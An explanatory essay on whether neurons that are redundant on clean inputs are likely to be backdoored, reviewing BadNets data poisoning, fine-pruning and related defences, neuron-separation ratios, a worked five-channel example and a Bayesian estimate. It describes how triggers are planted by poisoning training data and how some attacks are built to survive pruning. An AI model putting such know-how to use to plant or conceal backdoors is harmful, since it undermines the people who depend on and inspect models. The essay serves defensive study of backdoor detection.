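# Does redundancy on benign inputs show that a neuron is backdoored?

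## What makes a neuron redundant, and what makes it backdoored?

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, called benign or clean, the network behaves as its user expects. Several groups demonstrated such attacks on deep networks in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign detector that recognised ordinary stop signs nearly as well as a detector without a backdoor, but labelled about nine in ten of them as speed-limit signs when the picture included a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. They planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They copied training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels to the ones they wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

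Testing the finished model on clean data does not expose the attack. In a simple experiment on handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner of the image. The backdoored network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the attack, and in some versions it was slightly lower. The backdoored network gave almost every triggered digit the attacker's label, so the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which a model does what the attacker wants) was close to 100%.

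Studies of backdoor removal usually assume that the defender has the suspect model and a small clean dataset, but neither the original training data nor the trigger. In the main experiments of *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021), the clean dataset was 500 images, 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without a triggered input, the defender cannot observe the backdoor operating and has to look for parts of the network that seem not to belong.

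### The suspicion and its two directions

Much of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, a long-established design for classifying images. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters, small blocks of learned weights, across its input, and each filter produces one output map, called a channel. Every unit in a channel uses the same filter, so backdoor researchers usually treat the whole channel as one neuron. In *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), pruning a neuron means removing one output channel. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a mask that multiplies the filter's weights by zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Wu and Wang also zero the weights but keep the neuron's bias, the constant added to its weighted input, to avoid reducing clean accuracy further. By their count, ResNet-18,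 a common image network, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, few enough to examine one at a time.

The idea that neurons inactive on clean inputs may be backdoored goes back to Gu and colleagues' work on the road-sign detector. They averaged the activations in its last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered images, and found three groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues based a defence on this observation. It removes the neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, which should also remove the backdoor.

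Whether that works in general depends on how redundancy relates to being backdoored. A neuron is redundant if removing it hardly changes the model's performance on benign inputs, whether or not the neuron is active on them. A neuron is backdoored if removing it weakens the backdoor, whatever else the neuron does. Neither property is defined in terms of the other, so any link between them is an empirical fact about trained networks. The claim that backdoored neurons are redundant is therefore separate from the claim that redundant neurons are backdoored.

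Neither redundancy nor being backdoored implies the other. Suppose a layer has 200 redundant neurons, and the backdoor uses five of them and no other neurons. Every backdoored neuron is then redundant, but a redundant neuron picked at random has only a 1 in 40 chance of being backdoored. Now suppose the layer has only five redundant neurons, and the backdoor uses all of them along with twenty others that detect fur or wheels. Every redundant neuron is then backdoored, but most backdoored neurons are not redundant.

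The difference matters in practice because defenders have different goals. Removing every redundant neuron will disable a backdoor if the backdoored neurons are redundant, and it does little harm if many clean neurons are removed too. But a defender who wants to identify a particular neuron as backdoored because it is redundant needs the converse to be true, that redundant neurons are backdoored.

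### Four measures of what a neuron does for benign inputs

"Hardly changes the model's performance" still leaves open what to measure. The literature uses four quantities, and they can disagree about the same neuron.

The measure of redundancy that takes the least computation is mean activation. The defender runs the clean dataset through the network and averages each neuron's output. Most of the networks at issue use the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so outputs never fall below zero. Liu and colleagues call a neuron active if its output is above zero and dormant if it equals zero. In practice, a neuron counts as dormant if its average is at or near zero. But a neuron can fire without mattering to the network's answer, as several papers on shrinking networks for speed rather than security have pointed out. *Subspace Node Pruning*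 (2024) reports that units are often so redundant in their activity that the remaining units could carry much of a removed unit's contribution, given suitable changes to their outgoing weights. A low average can also mislead, because a neuron that fires strongly on only one image in a hundred may still decide how the network classifies those images.

A neuron's clean loss change is how much the loss on the clean dataset rises when that neuron is removed. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it falls as the model puts more probability on the right label. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) describes loss with and without a component as a widely used criterion of importance. Computing the change exactly requires a separate evaluation for every neuron, so researchers often estimate it from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Removing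 a neuron sometimes lowers the loss. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) uses the squared change, which treats a fall and a rise of the same size alike, and Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, use the absolute value when they rank filters.

Weight norm can be computed without any data. It is the overall size of a filter's weights, either the sum of their absolute values or the square root of the sum of their squares. A small norm is taken as a sign of redundancy because training usually includes weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, so weights that do little to reduce the loss shrink. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) supports this, reporting that removing the smallest filters worked better than removing the same number of random or large ones. But a small norm is only weak evidence of redundancy.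 *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018) reports that in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the smallest norm was around 0.8 and the filters with the smallest norms still contributed significantly. A large norm doesn't prove that a filter is important on benign inputs either, because the norm also includes any weights that serve a trigger. Li and colleagues found that most backdoor filters had larger norms than clean filters with the same clean loss change.

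The remaining measure, sensitivity to perturbation, comes in two versions. Wu and Wang perturb the neuron itself. They multiply its weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, keep δ and ξ within a fixed range around zero, and search for the values, across all neurons together, that raise the clean loss most. Zheng and colleagues consider perturbations of the input image instead, and ask how far a channel's output can move for a given change in the image. The largest such ratio is the channel Lipschitz constant, and an upper bound on it follows from the weights alone. (They abbreviate it CLC, which is also Li and colleagues' abbreviation for clean loss change. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

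Sensitivity differs somewhat from the other properties because it concerns what a neuron could do under altered conditions more than what it does now. A neuron may be dormant on every clean image, with a clean loss change of zero, and still respond strongly to a small perturbation. Several defences use sensitivity for this reason.

### Clean loss change, backdoor loss change and four types of filter

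Clean loss change has a counterpart on the attacker's side. Write *F* for the network, *F*₋ᵢ for the same network without filter *i*, *L* for the loss, δ(*x*) for the image *x* with the trigger added, and *S*(*y*) for the label that the attacker wants in place of the true label *y*. With E for the average over a test set, Li and colleagues define:

$$\text{clean loss change}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,L(F_{-i}(x),\, y) - \mathbb{E}\,L(F(x),\, y)$$

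$$\text{backdoor loss change}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,L(F_{-i}(\delta(x)),\, S(y)) - \mathbb{E}\,L(F(\delta(x)),\, S(y))$$

A positive backdoor loss change means that the network does worse at the attacker's task once the filter is removed. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, by Zheng, Tang and colleagues, instead scores triggered images against their true labels, so its backdoor loss is high while the backdoor works and falls when pruning damages the backdoor. The paper therefore subtracts in the opposite order, and counts a neuron as backdoored if the fall exceeds a chosen threshold. The two definitions express the same idea, but anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check which label the loss refers to.

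With one threshold for each loss change, every filter falls into one of the four types that Li and colleagues distinguish:

| | Clean loss change high | Clean loss change low |
|---|---|---|
| **Backdoor loss change high** | hybrid | backdoor |
| **Backdoor loss change low** | clean | redundant |

"Redundant" has a narrower meaning in this table than in the earlier definition, applying only to filters in the bottom right cell, which matter to neither task. Redundancy on benign inputs covers the whole right-hand column, and the hypothesis under examination is about how neurons in that column divide between its two cells. A backdoored neuron can be anywhere in the top row.

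Li and colleagues also use "neuron" for something smaller than a channel. In their account, a filter contains many neurons, each serving either the clean task or the backdoor task, and a hybrid filter contains both kinds. They assume this separation within a filter, but they observed whole filters serving both tasks in ResNet-18 networks under several attacks. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies spiking networks, whose units communicate by discrete pulses, and reports a backdoor inside neurons that also have a normal function.

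The defender can compute clean loss change but not backdoor loss change, which requires triggered images. Benign redundancy is attractive as a possible substitute for backdoor loss change. The defender also cannot use trigger-activated change, Zheng and colleagues' name for the average difference that the trigger makes to a channel's output, because it requires the same images. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, reconstruct an approximate trigger from the model, so their backdoor loss change is an estimate. They also warn that removing several filters together has a nonlinear effect on the loss, so the values for single filters do not simply add up.

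### A network small enough to check by hand

Five channels and one sum are enough to show how these notions come apart. Let a network decide whether an image belongs to a target class by computing

score = H + T − N1 − N2 + 1,

where a positive score means the target class. H detects a feature of real target images. N1 and N2 both detect the same evidence against the target class. T is a channel that no clean image activates, and a fifth channel, D, never fires on anything, so it drops out of the sum.

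The network classifies both kinds of clean image correctly. A non-target image gives N1 = N2 = 4 and zero on the other channels, for a score of −7. A target image gives N1 = N2 = 2 and H = 6, for a score of 3.

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in two versions of this network. The trigger raises T by 12 in network 1, while in network 2 it raises H by 12 and doesn't change T. In both networks, a non-target image with the trigger scores 12 − 8 + 1 = 5, and the network assigns it to the target class.

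The table below shows the results of removing channels. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for an image with score *s* that should be classified as target, and ln(1 + eˢ) for one that should not. The clean set contains equal numbers of target and non-target images, and the backdoor loss is measured on non-target images with the trigger.

| Removed | Clean non-target score | Clean target score | Clean loss change | Backdoor loss change, network 1 | Backdoor loss change, network 2 |
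|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −7 | 3 | – | – | – |
| N1 | −3 | 5 | 0.003 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| H | −7 | −3 | 1.500 | 0 | 6.994 |
| T | −7 | 3 | 0 | 6.994 | 0 |
| D | −7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N1 and N2 | 1 | 7 | 0.632 | −0.007 | −0.007 |

N1 is active on every clean image, but the network classifies every clean image correctly without it because N2 supplies the same evidence. N1 is therefore redundant but not dormant. It is also not backdoored, because it pulls triggered images away from the target class, and removing it makes the attacker's task slightly easier. The change in clean loss from removing N1 is not exactly zero, so a classification based on sign alone would count it as a clean filter. A sensible classification therefore needs thresholds as well as signs.

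Ranking neurons by mean activation does not identify the redundant ones here. N1, N2 and H all average 3 over the balanced clean set, but the network can lose either N1 or N2 and still work, while removing H gives every target image a score of −3, on the wrong side of zero. The last row shows that the effects of removing neurons are not additive. Removing N1 or N2 alone changes clean loss by 0.003, but removing both gives non-target images a score of 1, and the network misclassifies all of them. A defender who deleted every individually redundant neuron would therefore break this classifier.

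On clean data, T and D cannot be distinguished by activation or by removal, because both stay at zero and deleting either changes no score. But in network 1 the backdoor depends entirely on T, and D contributes nothing to it. Four of the five channels (N1, N2, T and D) are redundant on benign inputs, and only T is backdoored. So in network 1 the backdoored neuron is redundant, but most of the redundant neurons are not backdoored.

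Whether weight norm or sensitivity can distinguish T from D depends on their weights, which the example has not yet specified. Suppose that on a clean non-target image T receives a weighted input of 10 and has a bias of −11. The sum is negative, so T stays at zero, and a trigger that adds 13 to the weighted input brings T to 12. A perturbation like Wu and Wang's that scales the weights up by 40% and the bias down by 40% changes the clean image's sum to 14 − 6.6 = 7.4. T then fires without any trigger, and the clean image scores 0.4 and is classified as the target class. This is essentially Wu and Wang's explanation of why a neuron that is dormant on clean data can still be sensitive. If D has weights of zero and a negative bias, no such rescaling will activate it, so the two channels can be told apart. But D might instead have large weights tuned to a harmless feature missing from the defender's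 few hundred images, and then it could look just like T.

Pruning the dormant channels in network 2, T and D, leaves the triggered score at 5 because the backdoor runs through H. Removing H stops the attack, but H is also the only channel whose removal ruins the classification of real target images, which makes it a hybrid neuron. Liu and colleagues had already noted that a backdoor in a ReLU network can depend on how strongly a neuron fires instead of on which neurons fire, because a ReLU output has no upper limit. In this example, H is 6 for a real target image and 12 for a triggered one. They also noted that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. Here, driving N1 and N2 to zero would raise the score of a non-target image to 1 without pushing any channel above its normal range.

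On clean images, networks 1 and 2 have the same activations in every channel and the same scores after every removal. A network with the same five channels and no backdoor also has these activations and scores.

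## Why might a backdoor use neurons that benign inputs do not?

In the five-channel example, network 1's backdoor uses a channel that no clean image activates, while network 2's uses a channel that clean images need. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect network 1 rather than network 2. The outcome depends on how training distributes the tasks of classifying clean images and responding to the trigger across the channels. The first experiments on real networks mostly found something like network 1.

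### Neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues examined the insides of their digit classifiers and road-sign detectors. In the digit classifiers, some first-layer filters seemed dedicated to recognising the trigger. They based this on pictures of the weights and did not report how the filters responded to clean digits. Their trigger was also easy to separate from the ordinary task, because they put its bright pixels in a corner that they had checked was dark in every clean image.

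They found no such filters in the first layer of the road-sign detectors, and suggested that this was partly because signs, and therefore triggers, appear at many sizes and angles. The network might instead build a trigger detector over several layers, starting from edges and patches of colour. The neurons that responded only to the trigger were in the last convolutional layer, where all the other neurons had the same average activations with and without the trigger.

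A second experiment tested whether these neurons contribute to the misbehaviour or merely accompany it. Gu and colleagues multiplied the neurons' incoming weights by a factor *k*. Then, as a user might, they kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network on clean Swedish road signs. Without amplification (*k* = 1), the retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. At *k* = 20 the figures were 68.3% and 45.1%, and at *k* = 100 they were 59.4% and 30.8%. Amplifying the neurons made the trigger more damaging, so they help cause the errors.

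But accuracy on clean signs also fell by 15.5 percentage points. Amplifying the neurons could only have caused this if some clean Swedish signs activated them, either from the start or once the larger weights pushed them over their thresholds. A neuron can therefore seem to respond only to a trigger when tested on one set of clean images and still affect how the network classifies another set. The result does not show that the neurons were active on the original clean data, because the backdoored network had learned from American signs.

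### Spare capacity

Gu and colleagues describe an ideal backdoor as a separate network that detects the trigger and overrides the ordinary network when the trigger is present. An attacker who has to deliver a network of the customer's design cannot add neurons, so the existing ones have to detect the trigger. Liu and colleagues infer that the network has spare capacity for this, because a poisoned network learns a second task with little or no loss of accuracy on the first. Work on shrinking networks for speed also supports this inference, since many networks can lose a large share of their neurons and remain accurate.

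The way ReLU networks learn offers a reason why the trigger might settle in the unused neurons. When an input leaves a neuron's output at zero, a tiny change to the neuron's weights or bias usually leaves it there, so that input contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient. Suppose that only triggered images activate a particular neuron. Then only triggered images contribute to its gradient and, weight decay aside, training fits its weights entirely to the attacker's task. A neuron that also fires on clean images gets gradients from both tasks, and the clean examples push back against any change that raises the clean loss. (Liu and colleagues use the same property to explain why further training on clean data can leave a backdoor intact.)

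This makes dormant neurons a convenient place for a backdoor, but a network can also have spare capacity in neurons that clean inputs use, such as channel H in network 2. If a backdoor barely reduces clean accuracy, that is evidence that the network had spare capacity for it, but a further experiment is needed to show that the capacity was in dormant neurons.

### Pruning the quietest channels first

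Liu and colleagues ran that experiment. They first confirmed that face and speech recognition networks, like the road-sign detector, had neurons in the last convolutional layer that were quiet on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. Their pruning defence ranks the channels by mean activation on clean validation data. The defender then removes channels one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and measures clean accuracy after each removal, stopping when it falls below a preset limit. They pruned only the last convolutional layer because they argued that later layers encode features more sparsely and removing a neuron there has a larger effect.

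"Fine-Pruning" describes three rough phases of pruning. The first channels removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next channels respond to triggered inputs but not to clean ones, so removing them lowers attack success while clean accuracy holds. In the last phase, the defender starts to remove channels that clean inputs use, clean accuracy drops, and the procedure stops.

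The three test cases reproduced attacks from earlier work:

| Task | Network | Trigger | What the attacker wants | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | DeepID | a particular pair of sunglasses | one chosen person's identity | 99% | 0% |
| Speech recognition (digits) | AlexNet | a noise pattern | the next digit up | 77% | 13% |
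| Traffic-sign recognition | Faster-RCNN | a Post-it note | any wrong class | 98% | 35% |

The face network's training data included images of 180 of the dataset's 1,283 people with the sunglasses superimposed and the target's label. The speech network's training data combined 300 triggered recordings with 3,000 clean ones. The traffic-sign network's training data included a triggered copy of every original training image, each copy with a randomly chosen wrong label.

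In all three cases, attack success fell sharply once enough channels had been removed, between 68% and 82% of the layer depending on the case, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. In a layer of 256 channels, such as the last convolutional layer of the speech network, that is roughly 174 to 210 channels. A real defender lacks the trigger and so cannot tell when this point is reached. The table's last column uses a rule that the defender can apply, which is to stop once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.

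Liu and colleagues' claim that the pruned networks are immune to the attacks fits the face network but is too strong for the other two. Success is measured differently for traffic signs, where any misclassification counts. They define it as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs, so 35% means that accuracy with the Post-it note was 65% of accuracy without it. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes on signs that the note partly covers.

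The pruning results are better evidence than the activation plots. The plots show which neurons respond to a trigger, whereas pruning neurons with low activation on benign inputs removed the backdoor and kept most of the clean accuracy. So, at least in these attacks, the backdoor depended on neurons in the last layer that contributed little to accuracy on benign inputs.

However, this evidence is about groups of neurons rather than individual ones. Pruning is cumulative, so by the time the backdoor fails, more than two-thirds of the layer is missing. The sharp fall might mean that a few channels pruned near that point carried the backdoor, or that many channels carried it, each able to substitute for the others, and it failed only when the last one was pruned. The experiments also don't prune earlier layers. If the road-sign detector recognises a yellow square by combining ordinary edge and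 colour detectors, removing one of those could weaken the backdoor and also reduce clean accuracy. That neuron would be backdoored by the definition used here, but not redundant.

In their survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) give the same rationale for pruning but add that pruning alone cannot remove the backdoor without significantly degrading performance. That was true of the attack Liu and colleagues designed to evade pruning, but in their three ordinary attacks, pruning removed most or all of the backdoor's effect with a 4% loss of accuracy.

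Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) also studied activation-based pruning, comparing ways of summarising a neuron's activation values. They found that the best criterion for pruning was the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value, and report that pruning by it significantly reduced attack success. The choice matters because a maximum captures a strong response in one small part of a channel, while an average over the whole channel dilutes it.

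### The neuron-separation ratio

A broader test came from Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences on image classifiers. Their neuron-separation ratio measures how far clean and triggered inputs rely on different neurons. In the penultimate layer, take the *k* most active neurons on clean inputs, *N*c, and the *k* most active on triggered inputs, *N*t. The ratio is the share of neurons in the combined set that do not belong to both:

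$$\text{neuron-separation ratio} = 1 - \frac{|N_t \cap N_c|}{|N_t \cup N_c|}$$

The ratio is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no neuron in common. Pang and colleagues measured it for benign models and for models backdoored by six attacks, before and after fine-pruning, the version of the defence that prunes the model and then briefly trains it on clean data. The table below lists their ratios beside the attack success rates from their comparison of defences on CIFAR-10, which averages each figure over ten backdoored models. The success rates after fine-pruning are calculated from the reductions they report.

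| Attack | How it works | Ratio before | Ratio after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (benign model) | – | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| BadNet | fixed trigger, poisoned data | 0.59 | 0.20 | 93.3% | 10.4% |
| TrojanNN | trigger tuned to excite neurons that clean inputs rarely activate | 0.61 | 0.19 | 99.9% | 13.4% |
| Reflection-Backdoor | trigger resembles a reflection of another image | 0.65 | 0.27 | 99.8% | 10.7% |
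| Adversarial-Backdoor-Embedding | training makes clean and triggered representations hard to tell apart | 0.54 | 0.18 | 95.3% | 10.8% |
| Latent Backdoor | training moves triggered images towards the target class's average representation | 0.61 | 0.37 | 100% | 72.4% |
| Input-Model Co-optimization | trigger and model optimised together | 0.64 | 0.38 | 100% | 73.1% |

Every backdoored model had a much higher ratio than the benign models, even under the attack that tries to make clean and triggered images look alike inside the network. Fine-pruning lowered the ratio in all six cases. The four attacks with the lowest ratios afterwards were also the four whose success rates fell to between 10% and 14%, close to the 10% expected if triggered images were spread evenly over ten classes. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. For the BadNet attack, this independently confirms,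 on a newer network, that fine-pruning can remove an ordinary backdoor with little effect on clean accuracy.

The figures are weaker evidence that pruning dormant neurons was responsible for weakening the backdoor. The platform's default setting prunes 95% of neurons, so a backdoored neuron would have to be among the most active to survive. Training after pruning can also weaken a backdoor by itself, and the figures do not separate the two effects.

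Pang and colleagues conclude that the neuron-separation heuristic is "in general valid". Under this heuristic, attackers look for triggers that activate neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs. The researchers also treat separation as an indicator of how effective an attack is. A defender needs a slightly different claim, that the neurons serving the trigger do nothing for benign inputs.

A high ratio doesn't establish that either. If the two sets of *k* neurons have *m* in common, their union has 2*k* − *m* members, and a ratio of *r* means that the shared fraction is

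$$\frac{m}{k} = \frac{2(1-r)}{2-r}.$$

Before fine-pruning, the ratios in the table run from 0.54 to 0.65, so in each backdoored model between 52% (at 0.65) and 63% (at 0.54) of the neurons most active on triggered inputs were also among the most active on clean inputs. The others were not necessarily dormant on clean inputs, because a neuron that ranks just outside the top *k* on those inputs counts as separate however strongly it fires.

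Part of the separation may also come from the change of class. A backdoored network classifies triggered images as the target class, and a classifier's penultimate-layer activations differ between classes even without a backdoor. The benign models do not control for this, because the trigger doesn't move their predictions to the target class. Comparing clean images of the target class with clean images of other classes would be a better control.

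In the five-channel example with *k* = 2, the two most active channels on a non-target image without the trigger are N1 and N2. Adding the trigger makes T the most active channel in network 1, with N1 and N2 tied for second. Whichever of the two takes second place, the sets of top channels with and without the trigger share one channel out of three, so the ratio is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. In network 2, H takes the place of T and the ratio is again 0.67, although H is the channel that real target images depend on.

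Results for the Latent Backdoor attack suggest that this happens in real networks too. The attack trains the network to give triggered images the average internal representation of the target class, so it aims for activity that ordinary images of that class also produce. Its separation ratio was nevertheless 0.61, the same as that of TrojanNN, which is designed to select rarely used neurons. Although the two attacks had the same ratio before fine-pruning, their success rates afterwards were 72.4% for Latent Backdoor and 13.4% for TrojanNN.

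### Later tests

Activation-based pruning remains a standard baseline. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it to models that process both images and text, choosing the largest pruning ratio between 10% and 95% that lowers clean performance by no more than 2.5%. The method is based on the idea that backdoors are concentrated in weights that are inactive on clean data, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) still describes as a hypothesis.

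Recent tests give less support than early ones to the idea that a backdoor uses neurons that benign inputs do not. But many of the recent tests come from papers that introduce a new attack and check whether it survives pruning, rather than repeat the original experiments. Researchers introducing a new attack have little reason to feature one that pruning defeats.

The most favourable of these results supports the hypothesis only partially. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tests fine-pruning on a model that generates molecules. With the least active 10% of neurons removed, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. At 20%, success fell to 67%, while 97% of the molecules generated without the trigger were still valid. At 30%, the figures were 54% and 86%. The paper presents this as a failure of the defence, since the backdoor was not eliminated. The evidence for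 the hypothesis is more mixed, because going from 10% to 20% removed a good part of the backdoor's effect with little apparent harm to molecules generated without the trigger. Here too, the training after pruning may account for some of the change.

*Temporal Poisoning* avoids that ambiguity by pruning without the training step. It ranks the neurons of a spiking network by their average firing rate on 2,000 clean samples, prunes the least active first in batches of about 1% of the layer, and stops once clean accuracy has fallen by 4 points. The remaining attack success therefore reflects pruning alone. This tests more directly whether a backdoor depends on neurons that fire little on clean inputs, but it is weaker evidence of how well the full defence works. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), attack success dropped clearly only after heavy pruning that also damaged clean accuracy.

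The amount of spare capacity also seems to vary between networks. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) applies the method to a vision transformer, an image classifier that does not rely on convolutional layers, and ranks the hidden neurons of all twelve blocks together. Removing only 644 neurons, 3.49% of the total, lowered clean accuracy from 78.88% to 74.36%, which was the largest drop the defender allowed. In the three convolutional networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the last layer could lose more than two-thirds of its channels for a similar drop in accuracy. The comparison is loose, because Liu and colleagues pruned a single layer, while *DF-LoGiT* pruned the whole depth of the network. Liu and colleagues also cautioned that all their networks were convolutional with ReLU activations, and that the defence might not carry over to other designs.

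## How likely is it that a redundant neuron is backdoored?

In the pruning experiments, researchers knew that a network had a backdoor and removed quiet neurons until the backdoor failed. Calling a particular neuron backdoored because it is quiet reasons in the opposite direction, from quietness to a backdoor. How likely that conclusion is to be true depends on how many neurons are redundant for reasons unrelated to any attack, and networks of the usual size have many such neurons.

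### Redundancy in networks that nobody attacked

In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) measured how often neurons output zero in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. They counted zeros at every position of every channel across the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection with a thousand classes. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels, 93% of the outputs were zero. Across the whole network, 631 neurons output zero more than 90% of the time.

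Removing filters is a better test of redundancy, since a mostly silent channel can still matter. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* reports that in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, each layer with 512 channels could lose at least 60% of its filters without any effect on accuracy, and almost 90% if the network was retrained afterwards. The paper suggests that these filters may contribute little because they work on maps of only 4 × 4 or 2 × 2 positions. In ResNets, fewer filters could be removed from some layers, especially those near the points where the number of channels changes.

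Some of this redundancy comes from neurons that die during training. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training input gets no gradient from the data, so it tends to stay at zero, while active neurons keep changing and can go silent at any time. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found that the number of dead neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 jumped early in training and that few recovered. A significant fraction of the 3,904 filters they counted ended up dead. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger regularisation, such as weight decay, increased the fraction of dead neurons, and the choice of optimiser also affected it. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know these settings, so they can't treat a large number of dormant neurons as a sign of an attack.

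A network's capacity to lose units also depends on its width. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained the same designs at several widths, removed random sets of units and counted how many predictions stayed the same. In two designs trained on ImageNet, the capacity to lose units grew faster than the network itself. (They call such units "prunable" and use "redundant" for units whose activity is a linear combination of other units' activity.) In another design, changing only how they set the initial weights made this growth much weaker.

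At the other extreme, *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) reports no dead neurons in three very small networks, each trained to tell two digits apart, even after 95% of the weights were removed. A dormant neuron would be more surprising in a network like these than in VGG-16.

### A hypothetical layer

In a hypothetical layer with 512 channels, 10 are backdoored. All 10 are redundant on benign inputs, and so are 340 of the other 502. That makes 350 redundant channels, or 68% of the layer, close to the shares that researchers have removed from real layers with little loss. The 10 is a guess, but a small number is plausible. Li and colleagues' defence removed only 30 neurons from each backdoored ResNet-18 and lowered attack success to 4% on average over ten attacks.

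Before any measurement, a channel picked at random has a probability of 10/512, or 1.95%, of being backdoored. Write *B* for "backdoored" and *R* for "redundant". By Bayes' rule, learning that the channel is redundant changes the probability to

$$P(B \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(R)} = \frac{1 \times 10/512}{350/512} = \frac{10}{350} \approx 2.86\%.$$

The probability is 10/350, or 1 in 35, so a defender who flagged every redundant channel as backdoored would be wrong about 340 of the 350. This figure applies only if the model is backdoored. If only one model in a hundred is backdoored, and the same layer in a clean model also has 350 redundant channels, the probability falls to 0.01 × 10/350, or about 1 in 3,500.

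Redundancy is weak evidence of a backdoor here because 67.7% of the channels that aren't backdoored are redundant, as are all of the backdoored ones. The table shows how the probability that a redundant channel is backdoored depends on both percentages, again for a model known to be backdoored.

| Backdoored channels that are redundant | Other channels that are redundant | Probability that a redundant channel is backdoored |
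|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 340 of 502 | 2.86% |
| 7 of 10 | 340 of 502 | 2.02% |
| 5 of 10 | 340 of 502 | 1.45% |
| 10 of 10 | 40 of 502 | 20% |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 502 | 100% |

If only 5 of the 10 backdoored channels are redundant, the probability that a redundant channel is backdoored is 1.45%. This is lower than the 1.95% for a channel we know nothing about, so redundancy is then evidence against a backdoor. For redundancy to suggest a backdoor, backdoored channels must be redundant more often than the other channels, which in this layer means at least 7 of the 10. The last two rows describe a network with little spare capacity, where redundancy would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor.

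### Neurons that serve rare inputs

Some neurons look redundant only because the clean dataset is small. Suppose a neuron matters for one benign image in a thousand. A random sample of 500 images has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no such image. In that case, the neuron's clean loss change may well be zero, and the neuron then looks to the defender just like one that serves a trigger.

A larger sample is more likely to include such images, but their effect on average accuracy can still be too small to notice. Even if removing the neuron made the network get every one of them wrong, accuracy over 10,000 images would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

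Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for losses of this kind by training 30 networks at each level of pruning and comparing them with 30 unpruned ones. On ImageNet, removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but in 170 classes accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. With 90% of the weights removed, average accuracy was 72.6% and there were 637 such classes. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger than the gains and fell on fewer classes.

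They also identified the images for which pruning changed the networks' most common answer. At 90% pruning, these made up 10.3% of the ImageNet test images but only 2.2% of those in CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes. The images were already hard for unpruned ImageNet networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, against 9% of the others. They also judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, against 9% of the others, so not every changed answer was a real loss.

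Hooker and colleagues' results show that a network can lose accuracy on particular kinds of input while its average accuracy hardly changes. The change in clean loss is also an average, so it can be small even if removing a neuron raises the loss on some kinds of input. Hooker and colleagues removed individual weights gradually during training, so their results don't show that whole neurons specialise in rare images.

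The size of the clean sample also affects how much harm a defence does. Li and colleagues tested theirs with between 50 and 2,500 clean images and found that larger samples preserved more clean accuracy. They attribute this to larger samples being closer to the original data, which helps the method recognise the neurons needed for benign inputs. More data would therefore show that some suspected neurons are needed, but dead neurons would still be suspected.

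### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Finding a trigger that works doesn't confirm that a neuron is backdoored, because triggers also exist for models that nobody attacked. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 such models downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed way of altering inputs that makes the model misclassify most of them as a chosen class, while a person would still classify them correctly.

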